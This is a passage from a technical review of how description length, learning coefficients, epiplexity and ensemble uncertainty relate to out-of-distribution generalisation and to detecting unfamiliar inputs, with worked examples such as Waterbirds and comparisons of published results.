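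The middle layers of a single network may also retain useful features. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) trained classifiers on intermediate layers instead of the penultimate layer (the usual choice), across several datasets, architectures and kinds of shift. The intermediate layers often did substantially better in the new domain. In many cases, a classifier that used an earlier layer and no data from the new domain did nearly as well as one that used the penultimate layer and a few labelled examples from that domain.

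This is compatible with the finding that spurious features show up in early layers, because a layer can contain easy spurious features alongside stable ones that later layers drop, and prediction depth only records when the answer settles. The result is a bigger problem for using usable information to choose a layer. In their proof connecting prediction depth with usable information, Murali and colleagues assume that usable information about the label increases at every layer. If so, choosing the layer with the most usable information in training would always mean picking the last one, which is often not the layer that works best in the new domain.

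## Does description length predict which rule a network carries into a new domain?

The probing experiments measured description length for one feature at a time, but a whole rule for assigning labels also has a length in bits. A rule that is short compared with the data it explains is unlikely to fit by coincidence, which is a reason to expect it to work on fresh examples from the training domain. Shortness is weaker evidence that the rule will work in a new domain, because a very short rule such as "water in the background means waterbird" can fail when the backgrounds change.

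Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to learn simple functions over complex ones. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a quantitative theory of which rule a network learns from a given amount of data.

### The cost of a rule and the cost of its errors

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same N training images, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. With a two-part code, the sender first transmits a rule p that gives a probability for each label, which takes L(p) bits. The sender then uses the rule to encode the labels, at −log₂ p(y|x) bits each, and the receiver uses it to decode them. A complicated rule takes more bits to send but may save bits on the labels.

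The average cost of a label is the entropy of the label given the image plus the KL divergence D(p*‖p) between the true probabilities p* and those of the rule. The entropy is the same whichever rule the sender picks, so the best rule minimises

L(p) + N × D(p*‖p).

L(p) is the model cost and D(p*‖p) is the excess data cost per label. Marty and colleagues hypothesise that a trained network ends up with roughly the rule that minimises this sum. Since N multiplies only the data cost, the best rule can change as the dataset grows. If rule B costs more to send than rule A but predicts better, their totals are equal when L_A + N·D_A = L_B + N·D_B, which gives

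N = (L_B − L_A) / (D_A − D_B).

With fewer examples than this, rule A has the shorter total, and with more, rule B does.

The next table uses invented numbers to illustrate this. The spurious rule classifies images by the background, and the robust rule classifies them by the bird. The domain-inferring rule uses every available cue, such as the look of a particular camera, to work out which training domain an image comes from, then applies the associations that hold there. It predicts best in training but may fail in a new domain.

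| Rule | Model cost (bits) | Excess bits per label | Total, 1,000 examples | Total, 100,000 examples | Total, 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 100 | 0.30 | 400 | 30,100 | 300,100 |
| Robust | 2,000 | 0.05 | 2,050 | 7,000 | 52,000 |
| Domain-inferring | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The robust rule overtakes the spurious one at 1,900/0.25 = 7,600 examples, and the domain-inferring rule overtakes the robust one at 18,000/0.05 = 360,000. Between those two sizes, the network should learn the robust rule.

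In this example, the reliable rule is neither the shortest nor the most predictive, and the formula can't identify it because both costs depend only on the learner and the training domain. If the 100-bit rule used the stable feature instead, the totals would be the same, but more data would then move the network away from the reliable rule. There may also be no dataset size at which the robust rule has the lowest total. If the domain-inferring rule cost less than 2,380 bits, its total would fall below the spurious rule's before the robust rule's did.

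The group counts in Waterbirds imply that encoding the 4,795 training labels takes about 1,170 bits, given each image's background and how common each type of bird is on each background. If the bird determines every label, a rule that reads the bird gives a shorter total only if it takes fewer than about 1,170 extra bits to describe compared with the background rule. In Waterbirds-100%, the background rule makes no errors, so the bird rule gives a longer total if it takes any more bits to describe.

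A rule's description length, L(p), depends on what the learner starts with. Marty and colleagues suggest that this is why pretraining helps. A network that has already learned the shapes of animals from other images needs fewer additional bits for the bird rule, so it can switch to that rule with less data. Training domains that differ more from one another can also make the network switch earlier, because they make the spurious feature less predictive overall.

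### Digits with colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a version of the coloured digits in which the network decides whether a digit is at least 5. Each image comes from one of two domains. In one, label 0 goes with green and label 1 with red, and in the other the colours are reversed. Colour alone therefore predicts the label only if one domain is more common than the other.

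Some images also have a watermark, a pattern of 32 binary pixels in the last column. Each domain has its own bank of K random patterns. A network that memorises all 2K patterns can identify which domain an image belongs to and then predict the label from the colour. Raising K makes this strategy more complex without making it less accurate.

They compared two cases in detail:

- In the first, there is no informative watermark, the digit is always right, and the colour is right 75% of the time. Colour is easier to learn but costs 0.81 excess bits per label, so the network should rely on colour when data is scarce and on the digit when it is plentiful.
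- In the second, the two domains are equally common, each bank has 50 patterns, and 15% of the labels are flipped. The digit is right 85% of the time, while watermark and colour together are always right, because the colour follows the flipped label. The network should rely on the digit at first and on the watermark once it has enough data.

To predict when the switch happens, one needs the model cost of each rule. Counting the bits in the stored weights would overstate it, since many different weights can implement the same rule. Marty and colleagues use prequential coding, the scheme described earlier for probes, in which a network trained on the labels sent so far encodes the next ones. Early labels cost more than they would if the receiver already had the final network. The sum of these extra costs estimates how many bits of the rule the network had to learn:

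L ≈ Σ [−log₂ p_i(y_i|x_i) + log₂ p_N(y_i|x_i)].

Here p_i is the network trained on the labels before the i-th, and p_N is the final network. Suppose the average loss is 1 bit on the first 100 labels, 0.6 on the next 100, 0.3 on the next 100, and 0.1 from then on. The model cost is 90 + 50 + 20 = 160 bits. So a rule is simple in this sense if the network learns it from few examples.

They estimated the description length of each rule by training networks on images in which they had shuffled everything except the relevant features. They also counted partly trained networks as candidates, since a network might learn only a rough version of the digit rule. Then they trained new networks on the mixed data at many dataset sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. The observed switch is the dataset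 size at which the drop for one feature begins to exceed the drop for the other.

Across all the configurations tested, the predicted and observed sizes were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.976. Making the colour noisier led networks to stop using it sooner. Enlarging the watermark banks delayed the switch from the digit to the watermark. The main discrepancy is that in the theory, networks change rules abruptly, while real ones changed gradually and used a mixture of features near the switch.

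This is unusually close agreement between a description-length theory and what networks do. But, as in the experiments by Lovering and colleagues, the prediction depends on measuring each feature separately beforehand. The researchers had to know the features in advance and be able to shuffle each one independently. The networks were small, with two hidden layers, because each point on a prequential curve requires training a new network from scratch. Marty and colleagues also note that real tasks usually have many overlapping, partly predictive features, which their candidate rules don't allow for.

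In the second case, reliance on the digit, the stable feature, peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then fell. More data from the same two domains made the networks better at predicting labels there but less reliant on the digit. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting training data can act as regularisation. This would help someone who already knew that the stable rule was the simpler one, but in the first case it would do harm, because the network would keep relying on colour.

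### Choosing among rules that fit equally well

If two rules both fit the training domain perfectly, neither needs excess bits to encode the data at any dataset size, so their description lengths differ only in the bits needed to describe the rules themselves. The local learning coefficient is one measure of a trained network's complexity, based on how precisely its weights have to be set. It comes from singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models in which many different weight settings can give the same function.

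Let vol(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at the trained solution. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give the definition as

λ = −lim log₂ [vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)], as ε goes to 0.

The learning coefficient λ is the number of additional bits needed to specify the weights when the loss tolerance ε is halved. For a single weight w with loss w², the settings within tolerance form an interval of length 2√ε. Halving ε shortens this interval by a factor of √2, which adds half a bit, so λ is ½. A model with d such weights has λ = d/2. Adding a weight that has no effect on the loss leaves λ unchanged, because that weight needs no bits. If the loss is w⁴ instead, it is flatter near its minimum, and λ is only ¼.

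Researchers estimate λ by adding noise to gradient descent, keeping the weights near the trained solution, and measuring how much the average loss rises. A small rise means the weights have a lot of room to vary, so λ is low.

For a Bayesian learner with n examples, the weight on a region of equally good solutions is roughly proportional to n^(−λ). If two solutions have the same loss but λ values of 10 and 12, then after 1,000 examples the learner favours the simpler one by about a million to one (1,000²). Real networks don't learn by exact Bayesian updating. Wang and Murfet say that the correspondence between Bayesian preference and the solutions stochastic gradient descent finds has some theoretical and empirical support but remains a hypothesis.

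Their experiment trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets as well formed or not. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Nested checks that every bracket closes properly, while Equal-Count checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The training data leaves out strings such as ")(", which have equal counts but bad nesting, so the rules agree on every training example. The omitted strings form the new domain, where only Nested is right.

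Wang and Murfet measured how giving each training example more weight would change the λ of each type of solution. They used the results to design two modified training sets and trained 100 networks on each of them and on the original data.

| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on λ | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Baseline | 31.0% |
| With "almost nested" strings added | Make Nested more complex | Rose for Nested, barely changed for Equal-Count | 0.4% |
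| With "almost equal" strings added | Make Equal-Count more complex | Fell for both, but much more for Nested | 49.7% |

An "almost nested" string is well formed except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules correctly reject such strings, but adding them to the training data led all 100 networks to learn Equal-Count. Correctly labelled data can therefore determine which rule a network learns, even when both rules agree on that data.

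The "almost equal" strings were meant to make Equal-Count more complex. They shifted the networks in the intended direction, but by making Nested simpler instead. Wang and Murfet suggest that the theory, which describes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large. The result is still good evidence that the difference in λ affects which rule networks learn, but weaker evidence that researchers can predict how a given change to the data will alter λ.

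The method also depended on outside information about which solution was which. Wang and Murfet used networks with the full range of accuracies on the omitted strings, from near-perfect Equal-Count networks to near-perfect Nested ones. One could sort the networks by their answers without knowing the correct labels, but someone would still have to decide which behaviour to encourage. Like any other measure of the weights, λ would be the same if the task had been to check for equal counts.

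There is more evidence that λ is related to generalisation within the training domain. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) studies grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to do well on held-out examples only much later. The paper derives formulas for λ in small networks with a quadratic activation function and uses them to compare solutions that memorise with ones that generalise. For a Bayesian learner, the theory links a lower λ to a lower expected error. It doesn't predict when gradient descent will move from one solution to another, but the paper reports experiments in which estimates of λ during training tracked the onset of generalisation. The task was addition modulo a prime, with a random part of the addition table held out. The held-out sums follow the same rule as the training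 sums, so this doesn't test domain shift.

### How much of weight space does a network occupy?

λ describes how the volume of good weights shrinks as the tolerance approaches zero. One can also estimate the volume itself at a fixed tolerance. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) do this in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They ask how likely it is that randomly initialised weights would land in a region around the trained network where its behaviour is nearly the same, meaning that the KL divergence between the outputs averages less than 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits. If this probability is P, then −log₂ P serves as a description length for the network. A network that occupies half as much volume takes one more bit to specify.

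They start at the trained weights, pick random directions, and measure how far the weights can move in each one before the network's behaviour changes too much. In a space with millions of dimensions, a few unusually long directions account for nearly all the volume, so random sampling typically gives volume estimates that are far too small. To reduce this error, they pick flatter directions more often, using statistics the optimiser already keeps during training.

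For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, which corresponds to 1.2 billion bits. Storing 31 million weights at 32 bits each would take only about 1 billion bits, so the figure is best treated as a loose upper bound on how much information the model contains. Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true values.

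To test whether poorly generalising networks occupy less volume, they trained two versions of an image network on CIFAR-10. In one version, they added a term to the training loss that rewarded bad performance on a separate "poison" set of images. This network still fitted the ordinary training images but did worse on new ones. It occupied less volume at the end of training, even when they measured behaviour only on the ordinary training images, where the two networks acted alike.

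For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other network's only after about 30,000 steps, around when its loss on fresh images started to diverge. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the poisoning initially slowed all learning, and a network that has learned less takes fewer bits to describe. Comparing volumes is therefore misleading unless the networks fit the training data about equally well.

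The result may not apply to spurious features. The poisoned network had to learn wrong answers in addition to the task, which takes extra bits, whereas a network that classifies Waterbirds by background has learned a simpler rule than the right one. If simple rules occupy more volume, as Scherlis and Belrose suppose, choosing the network with the larger volume would favour the one that relies on the background. Their main experiments don't settle the question because they don't include a domain shift. The volume estimate looks promising for detecting networks that have memorised something unwanted, but there's little reason yet to use it to detect shortcuts.

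### Structure that a limited observer can learn

The measures so far describe a rule or a trained network. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use the same two-part code to describe data. They aim to separate the part of a dataset that a learner can extract and keep in its weights from the part that will always look random to it.

Consider all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and let |P| be the length of a program in bits. Take the program P* that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]. Its length and its remaining uncertainty give two separate quantities:

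S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S_T, the epiplexity, measures the structural information in the data, and H_T, the time-bounded entropy, measures the random part. The time limit matters because some data looks random only to an observer with limited computation.

| Data | Random part | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|
| A repeating pattern, 010101… | Low | Low |
| Random bits | High | Low |
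| Output of a secure pseudorandom generator | High | Low |
| Cellular automaton with complex behaviour (rule 54) | Medium | High |

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that repeatedly update by a simple local rule. An observer with enough computing power could simulate rule 54 exactly with a short program. An observer with too little has to learn the larger patterns, such as shapes that travel and collide, so its best program is longer. Epiplexity can therefore exceed the length of the program that generated the data.

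Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity in two ways. The faster one is the prequential estimate described earlier, the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. This area is small for noise, because the loss never falls, and for simple patterns, because the loss falls at once. The other method, requential coding, trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up the KL divergence between the two at each step. It gives an explicit code for the student but takes two to ten times as long. The prequential estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

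The three invented rules show why high epiplexity doesn't imply reliability. If all of them run within the time limit, the epiplexity of the labels given the images is the length of whichever rule gives the shortest total description of the labels. That length is 100 bits below 7,600 examples, 2,000 bits between 7,600 and 360,000, and 20,000 bits beyond that. Epiplexity therefore rises with the size of the dataset, but only the 2,000-bit rule is reliable.

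Finzi and colleagues consider a different kind of generalisation. They argue that a network that has learned more structure is more likely to have components it can reuse on other tasks. In one experiment, they trained language models on chess games recorded in two formats, one with the moves before the final board and one with the final board first. The board-first format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, models trained on it solved chess puzzles about as well as models trained on the moves-first format, and were substantially better at judging which side had the advantage.

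Finzi and colleagues also found that text has more epiplexity than images, which fits the observation that pretraining on text transfers more widely. More than 99% of the information in their image dataset was random, such as the exact values of pixels. But text and images differ in many other ways that could explain the difference in transfer. The researchers also warn that epiplexity is "not a guarantee of OOD generalization to specific tasks", because a network can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to the task.

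### Selecting and generating data by epiplexity

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained a separate language model with 124 million parameters on each of the five largest parts of the Pile, a standard collection of text. Across the five parts, epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with the model's average accuracy on seven tasks it had not trained on. The size of the model's weights had a correlation of only 0.01, so not every summary of a trained model predicts this accuracy. But with five data points, the p-value for epiplexity is 0.05, and one unusual dataset could change the result.

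They then built EpiSelect, which forecasts each text source's loss curve during training and samples more often from the sources with the highest expected gain in epiplexity. The table gives average accuracy on ten tasks after training on 15 billion tokens (short pieces of text). The comparison method, ADO, also forecasts loss curves but doesn't explicitly maximise epiplexity.

| Model size | No selection | ADO | EpiSelect |
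|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

The standard deviations over three runs were between 0.1 and 0.5 points. EpiSelect and ADO are effectively tied for the smaller model, and EpiSelect's half-point lead for the larger one is probably real but small. Su and colleagues chose a newer and more balanced collection than the Pile for this test, because they had found that training only on the Pile's largest part, a set of web pages, beat ADO. The best method would have selected only that part.

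The data-generation experiment used two copies of GPT-2, one to generate text and the other to learn from it. The generator was given an epiplexity reward, based on how much each new batch reduced the learner's loss on all the text generated so far. Rewarding the generator for text that was easy to predict made it repeat itself constantly, and rewarding progress on only the latest batch made it produce text close to noise. The epiplexity reward avoided both problems.

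The evidence for better transfer is less convincing. After fine-tuning on seven language tasks, the learner's average score was 76.7, compared with 73.9 for the original GPT-2. But a learner trained on text from a generator that never changed scored 76.0, so epiplexity accounts for at most 0.7 of the 2.8 points. Most of the gain also came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, on which the original model's score varied a lot between runs. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement isn't specific to their method and that the differences between generators are small.

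These experiments measure whether training on a dataset helps with a range of later tasks. When they use fine-tuning, they have the same limit as Zhang and Bottou's species task. Success shows that useful features are available, but not which of them will keep their relation to the label without retraining.

### Memorised and generalised bits

One can also divide what a language model stores into memorised bits, which concern particular training examples, and generalised bits, which concern the process that produced those examples. Epiplexity makes a different division, between the structure a learner can extract and the randomness left in the data, whereas memorised bits are details stored in the model's weights.

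Marty and colleagues point out that memorising gives the shortest description when there are too few examples for a rule to save more bits than it takes to state. In the invented example, if the two labels are equally common and the image always determines the label, listing the labels at 1 bit each gives the shortest description up to about 140 examples. After that, the 100-bit spurious rule gives a shorter one.

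The distinction between memorised and generalised content is useful for studying privacy or overfitting, but it doesn't separate reliable content from unreliable content. A network could get every Waterbirds training image right by classifying by background and memorising the 240 images where that gives the wrong answer. The memorised exceptions take about 1,170 bits and don't help with any new image. The background rule saves about 0.54 bits per label on new images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds, so it counts as generalised. But when the association between birds and backgrounds reverses, this rule makes the network fail.

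Memorised content can also stay correct under domain shift. A language model that memorised a treaty's date from a single web page may give the right date in a conversation that looks nothing like its training text. So we can't tell whether a stored bit is reliable just from whether it came from one example or from a pattern across thousands.

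## Can information-theoretic uncertainty flag unreliable answers one at a time?

Uncertainty can vary from one input to the next, whereas description length gives one number for a whole rule or network. If uncertainty rose whenever a network was about to make a mistake, users could withhold just those answers.

Recognising an unfamiliar input is a different task from predicting whether an answer is wrong. A network trained on Waterbirds might receive an infrared photograph of a duck, unlike anything in its training set, and still correctly answer "waterbird" because the outline is clear. A network that relies on the background will misclassify a landbird on water, even though its training set contains 184 such images. The two tasks coincide when the right label isn't among the network's options, as when a bird classifier is given a chest X-ray and any answer it gives is wrong.

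### Disagreement as mutual information

Aleatoric uncertainty about a label comes from the input itself, as when a blurred photograph could show either of two bird species. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but won't remove aleatoric uncertainty. The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train a deep ensemble, a set of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, and measure how much their predictions differ.

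Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, derive the measure from the loss that a forecaster expects to pay. Suppose that one of M networks gives the true label probabilities for an image, and that each is equally likely to be the right one. The best prediction is then the average of their probabilities, p̄, and its expected log loss is

(1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) × (−log₂ p̄(y)) = H(p̄),

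because averaging p_m(y) over the networks gives p̄(y). A forecaster who found out which network was right would use its probabilities instead, and would pay (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) on average. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference:

H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m).

This is the mutual information between the label and the identity of the right network. It also equals the average KL divergence between each network's probabilities and p̄, so it is 0 only if all the networks give the same probabilities. The table shows the calculation for two networks and one image.

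| Probability of "waterbird" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 95% and 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The averaged prediction is 50% in both of the last two rows, but epistemic uncertainty is positive only where the networks disagree.

Now suppose three networks all learned to rely on the background. For a landbird on water, they give "waterbird" probabilities of 94%, 95% and 96%. All three are wrong, but the epistemic uncertainty is only 0.001 bits. In a new domain where the background is misleading 95% of the time, this ensemble would be wrong that often and have almost no epistemic uncertainty about any answer.

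A more varied ensemble would do much better. Suppose two networks rely on the background, with 95% confidence, and a third always identifies the bird with certainty. When bird and background mismatch, the two outweigh the third and the ensemble answers wrongly, but its epistemic uncertainty is 0.76 bits. When they match, the ensemble answers correctly and the uncertainty is 0.02 bits. Epistemic uncertainty therefore separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly in this example. It can work if at least one network has learned the stable feature, but changing the random seed may not be enough to produce such a network. In the experiments by Murali and colleagues, networks consistently ignored the stable half of the image when the spurious half was clearly easier.

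### Detecting unfamiliar images

Hofman and colleagues compared three versions of epistemic uncertainty, each derived in the same way from a different loss. Log loss gives mutual information. The Brier loss, which penalises squared errors in the probabilities, gives the average squared distance between each network's probabilities and p̄. Zero-one loss, which counts wrong answers, gives a score that is 0 whenever the networks agree on the most likely label. For example, if one network gives "waterbird" 60% and another gives it 95%, the zero-one score is 0 but the mutual information is 0.14 bits.

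They trained ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and tested whether each score was higher for images from other datasets. AUROC here is the probability that a random image from another dataset scores higher than a random CIFAR-10 image.

| Unfamiliar images | Mutual information | Brier version | Zero-one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, objects in other classes | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
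| Places365, scenes | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

Mutual information was also best with two methods that need less computation to get varied predictions from one network, and with networks trained on ImageNet or on photographs of food. Its lead over the Brier version was small here but sometimes large elsewhere. With an ImageNet network that randomly dropped some activations at test time, mutual information scored 0.969 on SVHN, compared with 0.580 for the Brier version. With the same method, it scored only 0.711 on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of unfamiliar objects that are hard for image classifiers to recognise as unfamiliar.

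Hofman and colleagues warn that the ranking may depend on how researchers construct the unfamiliar examples, and that the scores need a reasonable approximation of what the learner doesn't know. The comparison covers only versions of epistemic uncertainty, so it doesn't show that mutual information beats a simple baseline such as confidence. An earlier preprint by the same three researchers, *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), reported the same conclusion, so it isn't independent confirmation.

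### Predicting wrong answers

Hofman and colleagues recommend total uncertainty over epistemic uncertainty for predicting wrong answers. If a user keeps only some answers, the best ones to keep are those with the lowest expected error. An ensemble whose networks all give two classes 50% each has no epistemic uncertainty, but half of its answers will be wrong. Its total uncertainty is high because that measure also includes aleatoric uncertainty.

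If the aim is to avoid wrong answers, the matching measure of total uncertainty is 1 − max p̄(y), where max p̄(y) is the ensemble's confidence. This measure is the usual baseline.

Hofman and colleagues tested this with random forests (ensembles of decision trees) by having them identify types of forest cover from map data and classify poker hands. They rejected the most uncertain answers first and averaged the error rate on the remaining answers over all rejection levels, so a lower average is better.

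| Score | Forest cover | Poker hands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minus confidence | 0.204 | 0.156 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Epistemic, zero-one version | 0.233 | 0.193 |
| Epistemic, mutual information | 0.276 | 0.224 |

The measure that best detected unfamiliar images was the worst of these four at predicting errors. But the test data came from the training domain, so the results don't show which score is best under domain shift. The argument for total uncertainty also assumes that the ensemble's probabilities reflect its real chance of error. An ensemble that relies on a reversed background violates this assumption, and its confidence is as uninformative as its mutual information.

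### Uncertainty collapse in large models

Averaging can also hide disagreement between networks. Suppose that half of all trained networks would give a certain image a 95% probability of "waterbird" and the other half 5%. An ensemble of many such networks has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.71 bits. If we instead pair the networks at random and treat each pair's average as one member, half of the pairs contain one network of each kind and predict 50%. The epistemic uncertainty falls to 0.36 bits, and with groups of four it falls to 0.16 bits. The overall prediction is still 50%, but the measure no longer counts disagreement between networks in the same group.

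In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) proves that this uncertainty between groups shrinks to 0 as the groups grow, because every group's average approaches the same prediction. He tested this by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of 1 to 12. With larger groups, mutual information on SVHN images fell sharply and became slightly worse at distinguishing them from CIFAR-10 images. Kirsch notes that the loss is modest but large enough to separate the best detection methods from simple baselines.

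Kirsch suggests that a single wide network may behave like an ensemble, since it averages over many internal units. If so, the members of an ensemble of wide networks would disagree less. When he trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits, those made of wider networks had lower mutual information, both on digits and on unfamiliar images of clothing, while their accuracy stayed about the same. This is consistent with a theoretical result that, under certain conditions, infinitely wide networks all learn the same function regardless of their initial weights. But he calls the connection speculative and acknowledges that other explanations are possible.

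Detection can improve even when uncertainty falls. On the digits, AUROC for detecting clothing rose slightly with network width because the ranking of the images improved, even as the scores shrank. Kirsch cites an earlier study that found that detection got significantly worse on CIFAR-10 but not on the digits. Smaller scores are still a problem for fixed cutoffs. A rule that flags answers with more than 0.1 bits of epistemic uncertainty might work for small networks but flag almost nothing for large ones.

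Kirsch also tried to recover the lost disagreement. He searched a single wide digit network for ten subsets of its weights that each classified the training images well but differed from one another as much as possible. Together they had nearly as much mutual information as a real ensemble of equally wide networks, but the entropy of their averaged prediction was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the entropy of the original network's prediction. For large pretrained image networks, he skipped the step that averages over parts of the image and treated each part's prediction as a separate vote, with results he describes as "mixed but promising". Recovering disagreement would help if some parts of a network relied on the bird and others on the background, but not if every part relied on the background.

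### What changing the random seed captures

Members of a deep ensemble share their training data, so their disagreement doesn't directly reflect how the networks would have differed if the researchers had collected other images. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) measured how much this matters.

They repeatedly gave the training examples random weights to imitate drawing new datasets, and trained an ensemble with different seeds on each reweighted dataset. This let them split epistemic uncertainty into a seed component (disagreement between seeds on the same dataset) and a data component (disagreement between datasets after averaging over seeds). On four datasets, two of ordinary photographs, one of skin lesions and one of news articles, the data component was 0.21 to 0.55 times the seed component. The epistemic uncertainty of an ordinary deep ensemble was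 0.83 to 0.94 times the seed component, and the two had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96.

Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture the larger component. They prove that the total estimate approaches the exact Bayesian mutual information as the dataset grows, if the model includes the true labelling rule and its parameters have a unique best value. They acknowledge these assumptions may be unrealistic for deep networks.

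Neither component covers uncertainty about how a new domain will differ. In Waterbirds-100%, where bird and background always match, no reweighting of the images can produce a mismatch. More data from the same domain doesn't help either. For two labels, Jain and Bates show that mutual information is approximately

variance of the predicted probability / 2p(1 − p),

measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), where p is the true probability of a label. Consider a model that uses only the background and estimates how often it matches the label from n images. The variance of its estimate is p(1 − p)/n, so its mutual information is 1/(2n) nats. For the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, this is 0.00015 bits, whatever the image and whatever the domain. With twice as many images it would be half as much, but the model would still be wrong 95% of the time after a reversal. The calculation measures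 uncertainty about the relation between background and label in the training domain, which the model has learned almost exactly.

### Code length as a sign of unfamiliarity

An older approach ignores the labels and measures how surprising the input itself is. A generative model assigns each possible image x a probability p(x), and so a code length of −log₂ p(x) bits. Unfamiliar images should have longer codes under this approach. But in 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher probabilities, and therefore shorter codes, to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images.

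A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which takes 15 bits to encode but comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. A typical sequence has about 90 heads and takes 47 bits. Similarly, simple images can have short codes under a model of more complicated images. Later methods therefore compare an image's code length with its length under a second model or a general-purpose compressor, or check for unusually short codes as well as unusually long ones.

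Another approach is to cover part of an image and measure how well a generative model fills it in. Whichever scoring method is used, a model trained without labels may learn nothing about the property that makes an input unfamiliar.

### Label blindness

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that this can make detection impossible. They define an unfamiliar input as one whose correct label doesn't occur in the training domain. The theorem makes three assumptions:

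- The input has two independent parts, such as whose face a photograph shows and what expression the person has.
- The detector's training task depends only on the first part, and the labels depend only on the second.
- The representation keeps all the information needed for the training task and stores as little else as possible, as under an ideal information bottleneck.

Storing the facial expression would take extra bits without helping with the training task, so the representation contains no information about it. Choosing the training photographs by expression doesn't change this, because it leaves the mix of people unchanged. If the detector trains on every expression except anger, its representations of angry faces have the same distribution as its representations of other faces, so any score computed from these representations has an AUROC of 0.5.

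In practice the two parts are rarely fully independent, so Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error for predicting a label from a representation that carries little information about it. They conclude that detection will be unreliable when the shared information is zero or close to it.

Standard tests can miss the problem because they take unfamiliar images from a different dataset, where irrelevant features such as colour or style distinguish them from familiar ones. In their "adjacent" test, Yang and colleagues instead remove a random quarter of a dataset's classes before training and use images from those classes as the unfamiliar ones. The table gives AUROC as a percentage.

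| Method | Facial expressions | Car models | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a classifier trained with labels | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| Matching altered copies of an image, best score | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Predicting how an image was rotated, best score | 46.6 | 51.1 | 50.7 |
| Filling in covered parts of an image, best score | 55.3 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| Pretrained image-and-text model, best score | 58.7 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

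The three methods that train without labels perform close to chance, except the first on food. The pretrained model learned from captioned images, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It did well on cars and food, perhaps because its captions often named them, but poorly on facial expressions. Yang and colleagues point out that captions containing "angry" sometimes described things other than faces, such as a fist.

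Methods without labels work well when the unfamiliar images look very different, and they did reasonably well on held-out classes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The proposed remedy is to add a small number of labels, but Yang and colleagues don't specify how many. Labels don't fully solve the problem, since the best supervised result in the table is 78.8%.

### Domain feature collapse

Training with labels can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a network learns to distinguish types of colon tissue, and all its training images come from a microscope. Recognising that an image came from a microscope doesn't help the network choose between tissue types. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Domain Feature Collapse* that an ideal information bottleneck would discard this information. A network that discards it may be unable to tell that a photograph of a street isn't tissue. The theorem requires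 that all the training images come from one domain, that the features identifying the domain are independent of those identifying the class, and that the representation keeps only what it needs for the labels.

They tested this on 11 datasets that each cover a narrow domain, such as satellite images, playing cards or yoga poses. They removed a third of the classes to test detection of unfamiliar images within the domain, and used other datasets to test detection outside it. They report the share of familiar images that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

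For a network trained on colon tissue, this false-positive rate was 53.0% on average over eight outside datasets when the score was the network's confidence. For handwritten digits alone, which look nothing like tissue, it was 38.2%. (The abstract gives 53% as the result for digits, but the detailed results show that it is the average.)

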